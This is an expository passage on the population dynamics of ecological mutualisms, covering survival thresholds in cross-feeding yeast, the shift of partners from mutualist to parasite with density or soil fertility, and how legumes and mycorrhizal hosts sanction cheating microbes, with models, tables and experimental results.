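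Shou, Ram and Vilar (2007), in *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations*, built an obligate partnership from two strains of baker's yeast that could not mate. Cells need both adenine and lysine to grow, but the red-fluorescent strain could not make adenine and the yellow-fluorescent strain could not make lysine. When mixed, the two strains grew for a while on stored nutrients and then died. The researchers therefore gave each strain a mutation that made it overproduce the chemical the other lacked, and some mixed cultures then grew to full density.

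The partnership still worked poorly because cells released the chemicals only when they were close to death. Without lysine, yellow cells began to die after about 10 hours, and the adenine they released fed the red cells. But starved red cells did not begin to die, and so release lysine, until about 70 hours, when most of the yellow cells were already dead.

Shou and colleagues measured each strain alone and used the results to calculate what a mixed culture would need to survive. A dying yellow cell releases enough adenine to make a certain number of new red cells, and a dying red cell releases enough lysine to make a certain number of new yellow cells. One requirement is that the product of these two numbers, which was about 22, exceed 1. Otherwise the culture shrinks with every round of exchange.

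The chemicals must also reach a useful concentration. According to the calculation, the culture needed about 60,000 live red cells per millilitre by the time lysine release began, and at least one yellow cell had to survive until then. Even with red cells at their maximum density, the culture needed to start with about nine yellow cells.

The experiments agreed well with the calculated boundary. Cultures well below it always failed, and cultures well above it always succeeded. The proportions of the two strains mattered little. In tubes containing 1.3 million cells, every replicate grew at ratios from one red cell per 100,000 yellow to 10,000 red per yellow. At the lowest ratio, a tube contained only about 13 red cells. This fits the example above, in which 8 million of one species could make up for having only 1,000 of the other.

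Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. The researchers started three cultures with the same 11,000 cells per millilitre of each strain, and two grew to full density while one died out. The equations give a sharp threshold because they leave out the randomness of individual births and deaths. In a real population, the threshold is better understood as a zone in which the probability of survival rises from 0 to 1.

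The threshold can also fall over generations. Shou and colleagues grew five cultures through ten rounds of dilution and regrowth, about 70 generations. At the start, the cultures typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 cells per millilitre to recover from a dilution. By the end, 10 to 100 were enough. The researchers did not establish whether the cells had become better at surviving starvation or better at feeding their partners. They also deferred the question of how the pair would fare against cheats that take nutrients and release none.

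### How faster losses create a threshold

The yeast could not survive apart under any of the conditions in this experiment. In other settings, a change in conditions can make partners that could survive apart depend on each other to survive. Vet, Gelens and Gonze (2020), in *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect*, studied this in a theoretical model of two microbes in a chemostat. Each microbe produces a nutrient that the other needs, and a little of both nutrients also flows in from outside. The outflow removes cells at the dilution rate $D$, which acts like an additional death rate.

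For two identical species, they reduced the equations for cells and nutrients to a single one. With the values they use in one example, it is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[(1-N)(0.1+N) - D\right]$$

The factor $(1-N)$ represents crowding, and $N$ in the factor $(0.1+N)$ represents the help the species give each other. The 0.1 comes from nutrients flowing in from outside. When cells are very sparse, the per-capita growth rate is $0.1 - D$.

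If $D = 0.05$, the growth rate is positive even in the smallest populations and rises at first as they grow, so the Allee effect is weak. The populations settle at 0.95 whatever their starting numbers. If $D = 0.2$, the Allee effect is strong. Populations that start below a threshold of 0.13 die out, and those that start above it settle at 0.77. Above $D = 0.3025$, the cells wash out whatever their starting numbers.

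Vet and colleagues describe the species as obligate throughout, because neither can grow without the nutrient that the other makes. But at low dilution each could live on the inflow alone, so it is facultative as far as persistence is concerned. In this symmetrical model, the threshold appears at exactly the dilution rate above which the inflow alone can no longer sustain either species, so the change from a weak to a strong Allee effect is also the change from facultative to obligate.

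Obligate partners that have begun to die out may not recover when conditions return to a level they previously survived. In a simulation that tracked each nutrient separately, Vet and colleagues raised the dilution rate in steps of 0.08. Both species collapsed when it reached 0.24, kept declining after it returned to 0.16, and recovered only at 0.08. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and a slowly declining benefit can also produce it.

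The single equation predicts the general pattern better than the exact numbers. With the standard settings, the full model collapsed at a dilution rate about 50% lower than the single equation predicted. In both models, a threshold exists only if the two species together produce more of the exchanged nutrients than they consume, which resembles the supply requirement for the yeast. If they produce less, there is no Allee effect, and the inflow alone determines how many cells can live.

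Vet and colleagues did not test the model in a laboratory, but they cite experiments that found survival thresholds. In one, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues studied two yeast strains that feed each other amino acids (*Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, 2016). The pair was obligate or facultative depending on how much amino acid was freely available.

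### Patchy populations

All these models assume that individuals mix freely. *Tipping points emerge from weak mutualism in metacommunities* (Denk and Hallatschek, 2024) simulated species living across 500 patches, with random births and deaths and some movement between patches. Every species had a positive growth rate on its own, so the usual equations would predict no threshold.

Without mutualism, each patch could support about ten individuals of a species. A population that small eventually dies out by chance, so the species persists only if migrants recolonise empty patches fast enough. With one species, average numbers rose gradually from zero as migration increased past a critical rate. When many species helped one another slightly, numbers jumped instead. Over a range of migration rates below the critical one, abundant species persisted and sparse ones died out.

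When the species are sparse, they seldom meet on the same patch and get almost no help from each other. Each must then survive on its own, which it cannot do if movement between patches is too slow. Once abundant, they meet often and help each other enough to offset chance losses. They are therefore obligate partners across the whole landscape, even though none would seem to be one judging by its average growth rate on a single patch.

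The mutualism between any two species was weak. One individual of another species offset only 0.5% of the crowding caused by one individual of the same species. With 100 species, however, these benefits would together nearly double the number of individuals a patch could support, from 10 to about 20. The threshold also occurred over a wider range of movement rates as the number of species increased. The result is therefore more relevant to large communities than to a single pair.

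### Cycles and long delays

Two-species models of this kind cannot cycle if the partners always help each other, but costs can change that. In *Periodic Oscillations and Transient Dynamics Caused by Saturating Density-Dependent Benefits and Costs*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modelled obligate partners whose help raises births and whose demands raise deaths, with both effects levelling off. When benefits greatly exceeded costs, the two populations either settled at steady sizes or died out, depending on their starting numbers. When costs were too high, both always died out. Between these extremes, some starting numbers led to oscillations that either faded or continued indefinitely.

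A cycle begins with both populations growing. The benefit to the less numerous species then levels off while the burden of supplying its partner keeps growing, so that species declines. Its partner soon receives too little help and declines too. This removes much of the burden on the first species, which recovers. The ratio of the strains in Shou's yeast cultures also oscillated, from starting values as extreme as 1,000:1, before settling between 1:5 and 5:1. Delays in the release of nutrients may explain this better than the burden of supplying a partner does.

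Song and colleagues also found pairs that seemed stable for a long time and then changed suddenly, although conditions had stayed the same. One pair remained at nearly constant low numbers for about 1,500 generations before rising to a much higher steady state. Another stayed almost constant for about 6,000 generations and then began to oscillate. In a third case, oscillations that looked sustainable ended in extinction.

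Populations can linger like this near an unstable equilibrium, where growth and decline almost cancel out. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.127, a small gap between the populations and the threshold doubles only about every 8 units of time. Two equal populations that started 0.001% above the threshold would take about 100 units to get 10% above it. Populations can also linger when a stable equilibrium has only just disappeared, because they still change very slowly near where it used to be.

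The longest delays occur only when the starting numbers or the coefficients happen to lie very close to a boundary. Song and colleagues chose such values to show what is possible, so their results do not show how often long delays occur in nature. Because such delays are possible, however, a long record of steady numbers does not prove that an obligate pair is safe.

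## How a helpful partner becomes a parasite as its numbers grow

Obligate species die out when they have too few partners, and some can also die out when they have too many, because they supply their partners with food. Bees take nectar, ants take honeydew and root fungi take sugar. Each additional partner takes a little more, while the help the species gets in return levels off.

### Two tests of whether a partner helps

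Suppose $P$ partners, counted in thousands, change a host's per-capita growth rate by

$$\frac{P}{1+P} - 0.1P$$

The first term is a saturating benefit that cannot exceed 1. The second is the loss from feeding the partners, which is 0.1 for every thousand of them. The partners' net effect is the first term minus the second.

| Partners, $P$ | Benefit | Cost | Net effect | A few more partners would |
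|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | help |
| 2.16 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.47 | make no difference |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 | harm |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | harm |
| 12 | 0.92 | 1.20 | −0.28 | harm |

The net effect peaks where an additional partner does as much good as harm, at $1/(1+P)^2 = 0.1$, or $P = \sqrt{10} - 1 \approx 2.16$. It falls to zero where $1/(1+P) = 0.1$, or $P = 9$.

An ecologist could ask whether the host would suffer if all its partners vanished (a removal test) or whether it would gain from one more (an addition test). When the partner population is below 2.16, both answers are yes, and above 9 both are no. In between, the host would suffer from losing all its partners but gain from losing a few. In this range, an ecologist who cleared trees of ants might call the ants mutualists, while a colleague who added ants to the same trees might call them parasites, and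 neither would be mistaken.

Neither test shows whether an obligate host will survive. A host with $r = -0.2$ can grow only when the net effect is above 0.2, which requires $P$ between 0.30 and 6.70. With 8,000 partners the net effect is still positive, at 0.09. The host declines, but more slowly than it would alone.

*Emergent feedback between symbiosis form and population dynamics* (Becks, Gaedke and Klauschies, 2025) cites work on ants that guard treehoppers, which are sap-sucking insects. In that work, the ants' protection levelled off at high ant numbers while the costs kept rising.

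### Each partner as a consumer of the other

Holland and DeAngelis (2009), in *Consumer-resource theory predicts dynamic transitions between outcomes of interspecific interactions*, showed that models in which one or both species exploit the other can produce every combination of gain, loss and no effect, simply through changes in the coefficients. Their 2010 paper, from which the example of two partners settling at about 70 came, has these equations for exchange in both directions:

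$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = N_1\left(r_1 + c_1\frac{a_1N_2}{h_1+N_2} - q_1\frac{b_1N_2}{e_1+N_1} - s_1N_1\right)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = N_2\left(r_2 + c_2\frac{a_2N_1}{h_2+N_1} - q_2\frac{b_2N_1}{e_2+N_2} - s_2N_2\right)$$

In each bracket, the first term is growth without the partner, the second is the saturating benefit described earlier, the third is the growth lost by supplying the partner, and the last is self-limitation. In the third term, $b_1$ is the most that one individual of species 2 can take, $e_1$ is the number of suppliers at which it takes half that much, and $q_1$ converts what it takes into lost growth.

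As the number of consumers grows, the benefit to each supplier soon stops rising, but the cost keeps increasing in proportion to the number of consumers. If the number of suppliers, $N_1$, is much larger than $e_1$, the cost to each is close to $q_1b_1N_2/N_1$, so it depends on the number of consumers per supplier.

In a one-way exchange, such as nectar for pollination, the equations are the same except that the third term disappears for the species providing the service. Providing the service can still take time, as when an ant guards caterpillars. Holland and DeAngelis expect this to slow the provider's feeding, which changes the coefficients of the second term.

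### Consumers that ruin their suppliers

In this example, animals feed on a plant and carry its pollen, and the parameters are values that Holland and DeAngelis use for one-way exchange. The plant can live alone ($r_1 = 0.3$), but the animal cannot ($r_2 = 0$). Benefits reach at most 0.6, each animal takes at most 0.2, both self-limitation coefficients are 0.01, the half-way numbers $h$ and $e$ are all 0.3, and the conversion rates are 1. The plant population settles at 30 on its own, and at about 74 when it lives with the animals, whose population settles at about 60.

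Whether the two populations reach the stable state depends on their starting numbers. If they start at 10 plants and 20 animals, both grow until they reach it. If they start at 10 plants and 35 animals, both grow at first, but the animals increase faster, and the plant population peaks at just under 11 and then shrinks. Before five units of time have passed, the plants have almost died out and the animals have risen to about 54. The animals then die out too, because they have nothing else to live on.

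The animals do not stop in time because each one keeps eating nearly its full ration until very few plants are left. Hale and Valdovinos describe the same growth followed by collapse, and note that the collapse is immediate when there are even more consumers at the start. They place the boundary at a critical ratio of consumers to suppliers. In this example, with 10 plants, the ratio is between 2 and 3.5 animals per plant.

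If the animals had been able to live alone, with $r_2 = 0.3$, they would have survived the loss of the plant, but with a population of 30 instead of the 90 they could have maintained with it. Overexploitation raises a consumer's numbers for a while but lowers them in the long run. In a two-way exchange, either species can overexploit the other.

The thresholds for obligate pairs arose from too few partners, and adding partners solved the problem. When a partner becomes a parasite as its numbers grow, adding more would make things worse. Hale and Valdovinos instead recommend bringing the two populations closer to equal numbers.

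The removal test can miss the danger entirely. At the stable state there are 74 plants, compared with 30 without the animals, so the animals look like excellent partners. But with 74 plants, additional animals stop helping once there are about 8, and there are 60. If each animal's maximum take slowly increases from 0.2, the plant population falls gradually to about 45 as the take approaches 0.34. That is still about 50% more plants than there would be without the animals, but beyond 0.34 no stable coexistence is possible and the plants die out.

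With other assumptions, the change is gradual. *Transitions of interaction outcomes in a uni-directional consumer-resource system* finds that the interaction shifts smoothly between mutualism, parasitism, commensalism and amensalism (where one species is harmed and the other is unaffected) as the coefficients of a one-way consumer-resource model change.

Holland and DeAngelis concede that fruit-eating animals are unlikely ever to drive a plant extinct through overexploitation, although their model allows it. An animal can't eat more fruit than the plants produce, but the equations put no such limit on how much each plant can lose. The equations better suit partners that consume living tissue or offspring, such as pollinating moths whose larvae eat the seeds. Even in the model, they expect overexploitation by obligate consumers to be uncommon.

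### Root fungi in poor and rich soil

Mycorrhizal fungi live in or around plant roots, where they supply nutrients from the soil and receive sugars. Neuhauser and Fargione (2004), in *A mutualism–parasitism continuum model and its application to plant–mycorrhizae interactions*, started from a model of a parasite and its host and let the parasite do some good:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = rH\left(1 - \frac{H}{K+\gamma P}\right) - aHP$$

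$$\frac{dP}{dt} = bHP - dP(1+eP)$$

$H$ and $P$ are the amounts of plant and fungus, measured as biomass because individual fungi are hard to count. $K$ is the amount of plant the soil supports without the fungus, and it rises with fertility. Each unit of fungus raises that limit by $\gamma$ (gamma) and lowers the plant's per-capita growth rate by $a$. In the second equation, $b$ sets how fast the fungus grows on the plant, $d$ is the fungus's death rate, and $e$ is the strength of crowding among fungi.

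With a given amount of fungus, the plant stops changing at

$$H = (K+\gamma P)\left(1-\frac{aP}{r}\right)$$

This curve starts at $K$ when there is no fungus, rises to a peak, and falls back to $K$ at $P = r/a - K/\gamma$. Because the curve is a parabola, it peaks at half that value of $P$. The fungus fails the addition test beyond the peak, and it also fails the removal test beyond the point where the curve returns to $K$.

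Richer soil raises $K$, which lowers both limits. It also supports more plants, and so more fungus. As the soil gets richer, the amount of fungus therefore passes the half-way point before it passes the full limit. This is why the addition test always detects the change to parasitism in poorer soil than the removal test does, as Neuhauser and Fargione found.

With $r = 1$, $a = 0.1$ and all the other coefficients except $K$ set to 1, the results are:

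| Plant without fungus, $K$ | Fungus | Plant with fungus | More fungus would | Removing all fungus would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.32 | 3.32 | help | harm |
| 4 | 3.83 | 4.83 | harm | harm |
| 8 | 5.27 | 6.27 | harm | help |

The fungus changes from mutualist to parasite at $K = 3.2$ by the addition test and at $K = 5.5$ by the removal test, though neither species has changed. The fungus takes as much from the plant as before, but what it adds matters less in soil that already supports plenty of growth. In one of Neuhauser and Fargione's examples, a fungus that benefits a plant in poor soil holds it to 2.45 in rich soil, where the plant would reach 20 alone.

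A fungus that does more good can fail the addition test too. If $\gamma$ is very large, crowding hardly limits the plant any more, the fungus multiplies on the extra growth, and its feeding becomes the main thing that holds the plant back. The plant is still far better off than without it. (Rich soil can also favour a second fungus that takes sugar and gives nothing, if the helpful one grows faster but competes less well.)

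The term $eP$, which represents crowding among the fungi, matters a great deal. In *A framework for predicting the dynamics of plant-mycorrhizal interactions*, Dulay, Soriano and Amarasekare replaced $K$ with an explicit supply of soil nutrients and left out crowding among the fungi, so that only the amount of plant determines whether the fungus grows. In such a model, the two populations can settle only beyond the peak, where more fungus would harm the plant. If more fungus still helped, it would produce more plant, which would feed more fungus, and both would keep increasing.

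Dulay and colleagues found that when the fungus's benefits exceed its costs, the pair can die out if it falls below a threshold. When costs exceed benefits, the threshold disappears, but the amounts of plant and fungus may oscillate, as predators and prey do. Adding nutrients makes the threshold less likely. A fungus introduced into poor soil could therefore fail because too little was added, and one introduced into rich soil could fail at a low point in an oscillation.

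### Harm that keeps a pair stable

Harm at high numbers can be useful to a pair as a whole. In the linear model of mutualism, two partners that each gave the other a benefit of 1.5 grew without limit. Suppose the second species also imposes a cost that rises with the square of its numbers:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,(1 - N + 1.5P - 0.1P^2)$$

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = P\,(1 - P + 1.5N)$$

The pair now settles at $N = 6$ and $P = 10$, whatever positive numbers it starts from. Additional partners help species $N$ until $P = 7.5$ and harm it after that, which stops the runaway growth. Both species still end up far above 1, the level each would reach alone.

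*A mutualism-parasitism system modeling host and parasite with mutualism at low density* (Wang and DeAngelis, 2012) compares a model of this type with models of pure mutualism and pure predation. Parasitism at high density made the pair more stable than it was under pure mutualism. Mutualism at low density made it easier for the two to coexist than under pure predation, and it left more prey.

The same feedback can produce cycles like those of the obligate pairs described earlier, instead of a steady state. Becks and colleagues point out that the relationship then alternates between mutualism and parasitism, and that ecologists who overlook this feedback could misinterpret a series of population counts.

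So a change of sign does not by itself show that a partnership is failing. The worked example with $N$ and $P$ is stable because of this change, while the plant and its pollinators collapsed. The outcome depends largely on how the consumer responds when its supplier declines. In the stable example, the benefit to $P$ falls in proportion to $N$, so $P$ declines early.

### Two yeasts with a changing food supply

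Hoek and colleagues produced almost the whole range of interactions with a single pair of yeast strains. One strain needs the amino acid tryptophan and overproduces another, leucine, while the other strain does the reverse. Each day the researchers transferred a tenth of every culture to fresh medium, so a population had to grow tenfold daily to maintain itself. They varied the amounts of both amino acids in the medium, always supplying eight times as much leucine as tryptophan.

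| Tryptophan and leucine added (micromolar) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Both strains die out |
| 1 and 8 | Each strain needs the other |
| 8 and 64 | Each can live alone, but both do better together |
| 32 and 256 | The tryptophan-needing strain does worse than alone, and the other is about the same |
| Highest levels, up to 200 and 1,600 | The tryptophan-needing strain, which grows faster, displaces the other |

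Between these levels they found others, including one at which the leucine-needing strain benefited while harming its partner. They counted seven outcomes in all, which occurred in the order their model had predicted. Some cultures had not settled after seven days, so the researchers estimated their final numbers from growth up to then.

In the model, the growth of the tryptophan-needing strain, $X$, depends on its partner, $Y$, and on the added amino acids, $a$:

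$$\frac{dX}{dt} = X\left[\frac{Y+a}{Y+a+0.12}\,(1-X-Y) - 0.5\right]$$

The fraction is the saturating benefit of amino acids from either the partner or the medium. The next factor is the room left for growth, which both strains use up, and 0.5 is the daily dilution. Suppose $X$ is very rare and its partner $Y$ is either absent or at 0.2. When $a = 0.1$, the per-capita growth rate of $X$ is −0.05 without $Y$ and +0.07 with it, so $X$ needs $Y$ to survive. When $a = 0.9$, the rate is 0.38 without $Y$ and 0.22 with it, because $Y$ now contributes almost nothing that $X$ lacks but still takes up a fifth of the room.

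A partner that is helpful on balance can become harmful when its numbers grow or when more of what it provides comes from outside, because either change makes its next contribution less valuable.

The richness of the medium also affected how the cultures approached equilibrium. In poor medium, the two strains quickly reached equal numbers, but the total took a long time to settle. In rich medium, the total settled quickly, while the proportions were still changing after five days. A slow recovery in total numbers could therefore be a sign that a pair is close to collapse, even if nobody knows how either species would do alone.

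Unlike a plant and a bee, these strains are nearly identical genetically and compete for everything else they eat. When Hoek and colleagues reduced the competition in their model, mutualism occurred over a wider range of conditions and some of the other outcomes disappeared. The experiment shows that a change in food supply alone can reverse the sign of an interaction, but not that most mutualisms are so easily reversed.

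### Fertilised plants

Experiments on mycorrhizal plants give qualified support to the prediction about soil. In *Effects of nitrogen addition and root fungal inoculation on the seedling growth*, pine seedlings given any of four fungi grew better than seedlings without fungi when they received no nitrogen or a medium amount, but worse when they received a high amount.

*Plant–fungus competition for nitrogen erases mycorrhizal growth benefits of Andropogon gerardii* reports the opposite effect in that grass, which benefited more from the fungi as the experimenters added nitrogen. In unfertilised soil the fungi gave no growth benefit, and in one of two experiments they made the plants smaller. Plants without fungi stayed stunted however much nitrogen they received, most likely because they could not get enough phosphorus.

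The two results are compatible if the fungi's effect depends on which nutrient is scarce. When nitrogen was scarce, the grass and its fungi competed for it. Adding nitrogen relieved that competition, and phosphorus, which the fungi supplied, then limited growth. *Orienting the Interaction Compass*, a commentary on the yeast experiment, describes North American grasses that likewise gain from their fungi in phosphorus-poor soil but not in nitrogen-poor soil. Overall fertility, the $K$ of Neuhauser and Fargione's model, is therefore too crude a measure. Fertiliser should weaken the partnership if it contains the nutrient the fungus provides, and may strengthen it if it contains a different one.

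Dulay and colleagues report that on farms, too, commercial fungal inoculants can raise crop yields substantially, have no effect or lower them, depending on the soil, the crop and the microbes already present. In *A meta-analysis of context-dependency in plant response to inoculation with mycorrhizal fungi*, Hoeksema, Chaudhary and colleagues also found effects ranging from mutualism to parasitism.

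### How common the shifts are, and how well ecologists measure them

Changes of sign seem to be fairly common. Scott Chamberlain and colleagues analysed 247 published studies of mutualism, competition and predation, and found that the effects of mutualism often vary substantially with circumstances (discussed in Hoeksema and Bruna, 2015). Mutualism was the most likely of the three to change sign, but only slightly more likely than competition. These results come from studies that ecologists chose to carry out and publish, so they can't show what proportion of mutualisms in nature ever become parasitic.

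*Conditions Promoting Mycorrhizal Parasitism Are of Minor Importance for Competitive Interactions* cites another meta-analysis suggesting that mycorrhizal fungi parasitize their host plants, at least temporarily, more often than researchers had thought. A test on young plants could coincide with a parasitic period and miss a later benefit.

Most of this evidence concerns changes in conditions, and much less of it concerns changes in the partner's own numbers. The mealybug study described earlier, for example, varied the number of mealybugs but not of ants. Becks and colleagues say that data on how costs and benefits change with density exist for only a few systems, such as ants and aphids.

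An experiment that compares hosts with and without partners measures the net effect at only one partner density, so it cannot show the density at which the benefit peaks. Dulay and colleagues took most of their model's values from published measurements, including the 8–17% of a plant's production that its fungi consume. But they found no data on how much fungus gives a plant half the maximum benefit, or how much plant lets the fungus feed at half its maximum rate, so they had to choose values that let both survive. They also know of no study that has directly observed how the abundances of plants and their fungi change together.

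Becks and colleagues propose short experiments to find the density at which a partner's net effect peaks. The experiments would hold one species at a series of fixed densities and measure how much it harms and benefits the other. Testing whether those effects drive changes in population size would take frequent counts over many generations.

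## What keeps a partner helping when cheating pays

In the models so far, each partner's helpfulness is a fixed number. But within a species, some strains help more than others, and their offspring inherit the difference. If the more helpful strains reproduce more slowly, the species becomes less helpful over the generations. A partnership that is stable in the population equations can decay this way even if food and weather stay the same.

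In biology, a cheat is a strain that takes a partner's help and gives little back. The term does not imply intention, and most of the cheats in this section are bacteria.

### Why shared rewards favour cheats

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugar. They fix far more nitrogen than they need, which takes energy they could otherwise use to grow.

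Suppose a fraction $x$ of the bacteria fix nitrogen and the rest fix none. The plant grows better with more nitrogen and shares its extra sugar equally among all of them. If the sugar adds up to $b$ to a strain's per-capita growth rate and fixation costs $c$, the rates are

$$\text{helpers: } bx - c \qquad\qquad \text{cheats: } bx$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, bacteria that all help grow at 0.4, but a single cheat among them grows at 0.5. Cheats keep this lead of 0.1 at every value of $x$, so the helpers' share falls from 99% to 1% in about 92 units of time. By then growth has almost stopped. Every strain grows more slowly than when all of them helped, but a strain that started helping again would grow even more slowly. If the plant gave the bacteria more, cheats would keep the same lead, because a larger $b$ raises both rates equally.

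The plant also loses, because in its growth equation the benefit from each bacterium, $\beta$, shrinks in proportion to $x$. If the plant is an obligate partner, it eventually dies out.

### When help comes back to the helper

Cheats win here because the benefit a plant returns for one strain's help is shared among many strains. If $n$ strains share a plant in equal numbers, each gets back $1/n$ of the benefit of its own help. If bacteria from all plants compete with one another, helping spreads when $b/n > c$. In the example, this requires fewer than five strains per plant.

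Shared reproduction can have the same effect. Suppose each host carries one strain, leaves more offspring when that strain helps it, and passes the strain to a fraction $v$ of its offspring. The rest pick up a strain, quite possibly a cheat, from their surroundings. The helper recovers $vb$, so helping spreads if $vb > c$, which here means that more than a fifth of the offspring must inherit their parent's strain. If hosts pass on a mixture of strains, cheats can still outgrow helpers inside each host.

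Neither condition holds for most legumes. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains that seedlings acquire their rhizobia from the soil and that one plant usually carries several strains, so something else must keep the bacteria helping.

### Choosing partners and sanctioning them

A host can discriminate among partners before or after a partnership begins. *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?* (Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping "partner choice" for discrimination among potential partners. A sanction reduces the flow of resources to an established partner that performs badly, and a reward increases the flow to one that performs well.

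For partner choice, suppose that every strain a host admits receives sugar worth 0.5, and that helping again uses up 0.1. If the host admits every helper it meets, helping spreads as long as the host turns away more than a fifth of the cheats. That is a small share, but the host has to recognise them before they have done anything. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* describes two ways recognition fails. Bacteria that fix no nitrogen can acquire the genes for the chemical signals that admit them to a root, and bacteria that already have the signals can lose the ability to fix nitrogen through mutation.

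Sanctions and rewards avoid this problem because they depend on what the partner delivers. Let the plant share out a fraction $1-t$ of its sugar equally, as before, and give the remaining fraction $t$ to strains in proportion to the nitrogen they supply:

$$\text{helpers: } (1-t)bx + tb - c \qquad\qquad \text{cheats: } (1-t)bx$$

Helping spreads if $tb > c$. The table compares a fully general reward ($t = 0$) with one that is half targeted ($t = 0.5$).

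| Share of bacteria that help | Helpers, general reward | Cheats, general reward | Helpers, half targeted | Cheats, half targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.025 |

At any proportion of helpers, the plant provides the same total amount of sugar under both rules, but cheats take over under one rule and disappear under the other.

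The targeted part of the reward must also increase with how much each strain helps. Suppose the plant gave the full targeted reward of 0.25 to every strain that fixed at least 30% of the nitrogen it could. A strain that fixed exactly 30% would give up only 0.03, leaving a net gain of 0.22. A full helper would gain only 0.15, so the less helpful strain would displace it. In *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out that sanctions in real legumes must respond to small differences if slightly less helpful strains can gain by diverting resources to their own reproduction.

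### Soybeans and rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen

In 2003, Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans impose sanctions. They took a normally helpful strain and replaced the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen containing only about 0.03% nitrogen, which they estimated would cut fixation to about 1% of normal. They used a single strain because good and bad strains might also differ in other ways.

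They did this at three scales. In one experiment, whole plants grew in either air or the argon mixture. In another, each of 12 plants had half its roots in air and half in argon. In the last, they enclosed pairs of nodules in small chambers for ten days, one in air and the other in argon. The nodules in each pair were on the same plant and began at equal size.

Rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could, and the difference appeared in the nodules at all three scales. Nodules in argon also weighed less than nodules in air on the same plant, which suggests that the plants directed resources to productive nodules. Rhizobia that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sand afterwards.

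The plants seem to have done this by restricting oxygen. Within 48 hours, the nodules in argon had become less permeable to oxygen and contained less of it. A shortage of sugar would have left more oxygen in the nodules, because bacteria short of sugar use less of it. The researchers also considered whether the bacteria were starved of nitrogen, but calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have supplied enough for their numbers to quadruple in ten days.

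The experiment measured the penalty for failing to help, but not the energy a real cheat would save by not fixing nitrogen. The rhizobia in argon may have kept using much of that energy, since their nitrogen-fixing enzyme produces hydrogen when it has no nitrogen to work on. If not fixing nitrogen let a strain reproduce more than twice as fast, a penalty of one half would not be enough to stop it.

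The argon treatment also tested only rhizobia that fixed almost no nitrogen. A follow-up set fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100% of the rhizobia's potential (Kiers 2006). The rhizobia's reproductive success rose with the amount they fixed, so sanctions appear to be graded, which makes it harder for a mediocre strain to prosper. Sanctions were harsher when the plants also received nitrate, a form of nitrogen they can use directly.

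### Plants and fungi that choose each other

A rhizobium in a nodule has only one host. National Geographic's *The world’s biggest market (and it’s underground)* notes that this gives the plant most of the power, because the bacteria cannot retaliate. A mycorrhizal fungus can connect to several plants, and each plant hosts several fungi, so either side could favour its better partners.

Kiers and other colleagues tested this in 2011, in experiments that MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes. They grew *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa, with three closely related fungi, one of which passed more phosphorus to plants than the other two. They gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon and measured how much of that carbon ended up in each fungus's RNA. The fungus that passed on the most phosphorus received the largest share.

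The plants might have favoured that species for some other reason. The researchers therefore grew roots and fungi in Petri dishes with separate compartments, so they could vary what one partner could offer. When they gave the generous fungus phosphorus in one compartment and none in another, more of the roots' carbon went to the fungus in the compartment with phosphorus. With a less generous species, extra phosphorus made no significant difference. This species stored more of its phosphorus in long chains that the plant could not use.

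The researchers also reversed the design, letting the fungi connect to roots with plenty of sugar or roots with little. Both fungal species moved more phosphorus to the sugar-rich roots. The researchers concluded that neither partner can enslave the other, because each rewards partners that offer the best rate of exchange.

Bunn and colleagues dispute that interpretation. They suggest that plants short of nutrients make more sugar than they can use for growth, and that the surplus flows to whichever fungus draws it away fastest. A fungus with more phosphorus may be more active and so draw more sugar, even if the plant doesn't respond to the phosphorus it receives. Separating the two explanations would require measuring all the carbon a fungus takes up, including the carbon it respires, and none of the studies in the review did this.

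If the sugar a fungus receives depends on its activity, a cheat that grows vigorously and keeps its phosphorus would be well fed, but if it depends on the phosphorus the fungus delivers, the cheat would starve. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* gives some support to the second possibility. It used robotic imaging to estimate the flows and found that different fungal strains on the same host received carbon in constant proportion to the phosphorus they transferred. Such a fixed ratio could penalise cheats even if the plant did not evaluate its fungi. But a larger network might both deliver more phosphorus and draw more carbon, so the ratio alone doesn't show that a strain that withheld its phosphorus would lose its sugar.

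If the carbon is surplus, the plant loses nothing by feeding the fungus and needs no reward to continue. Bunn and colleagues tested this by combining experiments in which researchers shaded plants so heavily that carbon limited their growth. Plants with fungi still grew more than plants without them. The fungi were apparently not taking carbon the plants needed for growth, although these experiments could have missed effects on stored reserves and later survival. A fungus could still harm its host by competing with it for nitrogen, as seems to have happened with the unfertilised grass described earlier.

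### Hosts that discriminate poorly

Selective rewards are far from universal. Bunn and colleagues looked for experiments that compared two or more fungal species on the same plant. In eight trials, plants sent more carbon to the fungus that delivered more nutrients or promoted more growth, and in seven they did not. In another seven, the fungi delivered similar amounts or the results did not allow a comparison. Some of the eight positive results may not be sanctions. In one experiment, the plant seems to have limited its least cooperative fungus by switching on defence genes rather than by sending it less carbon.

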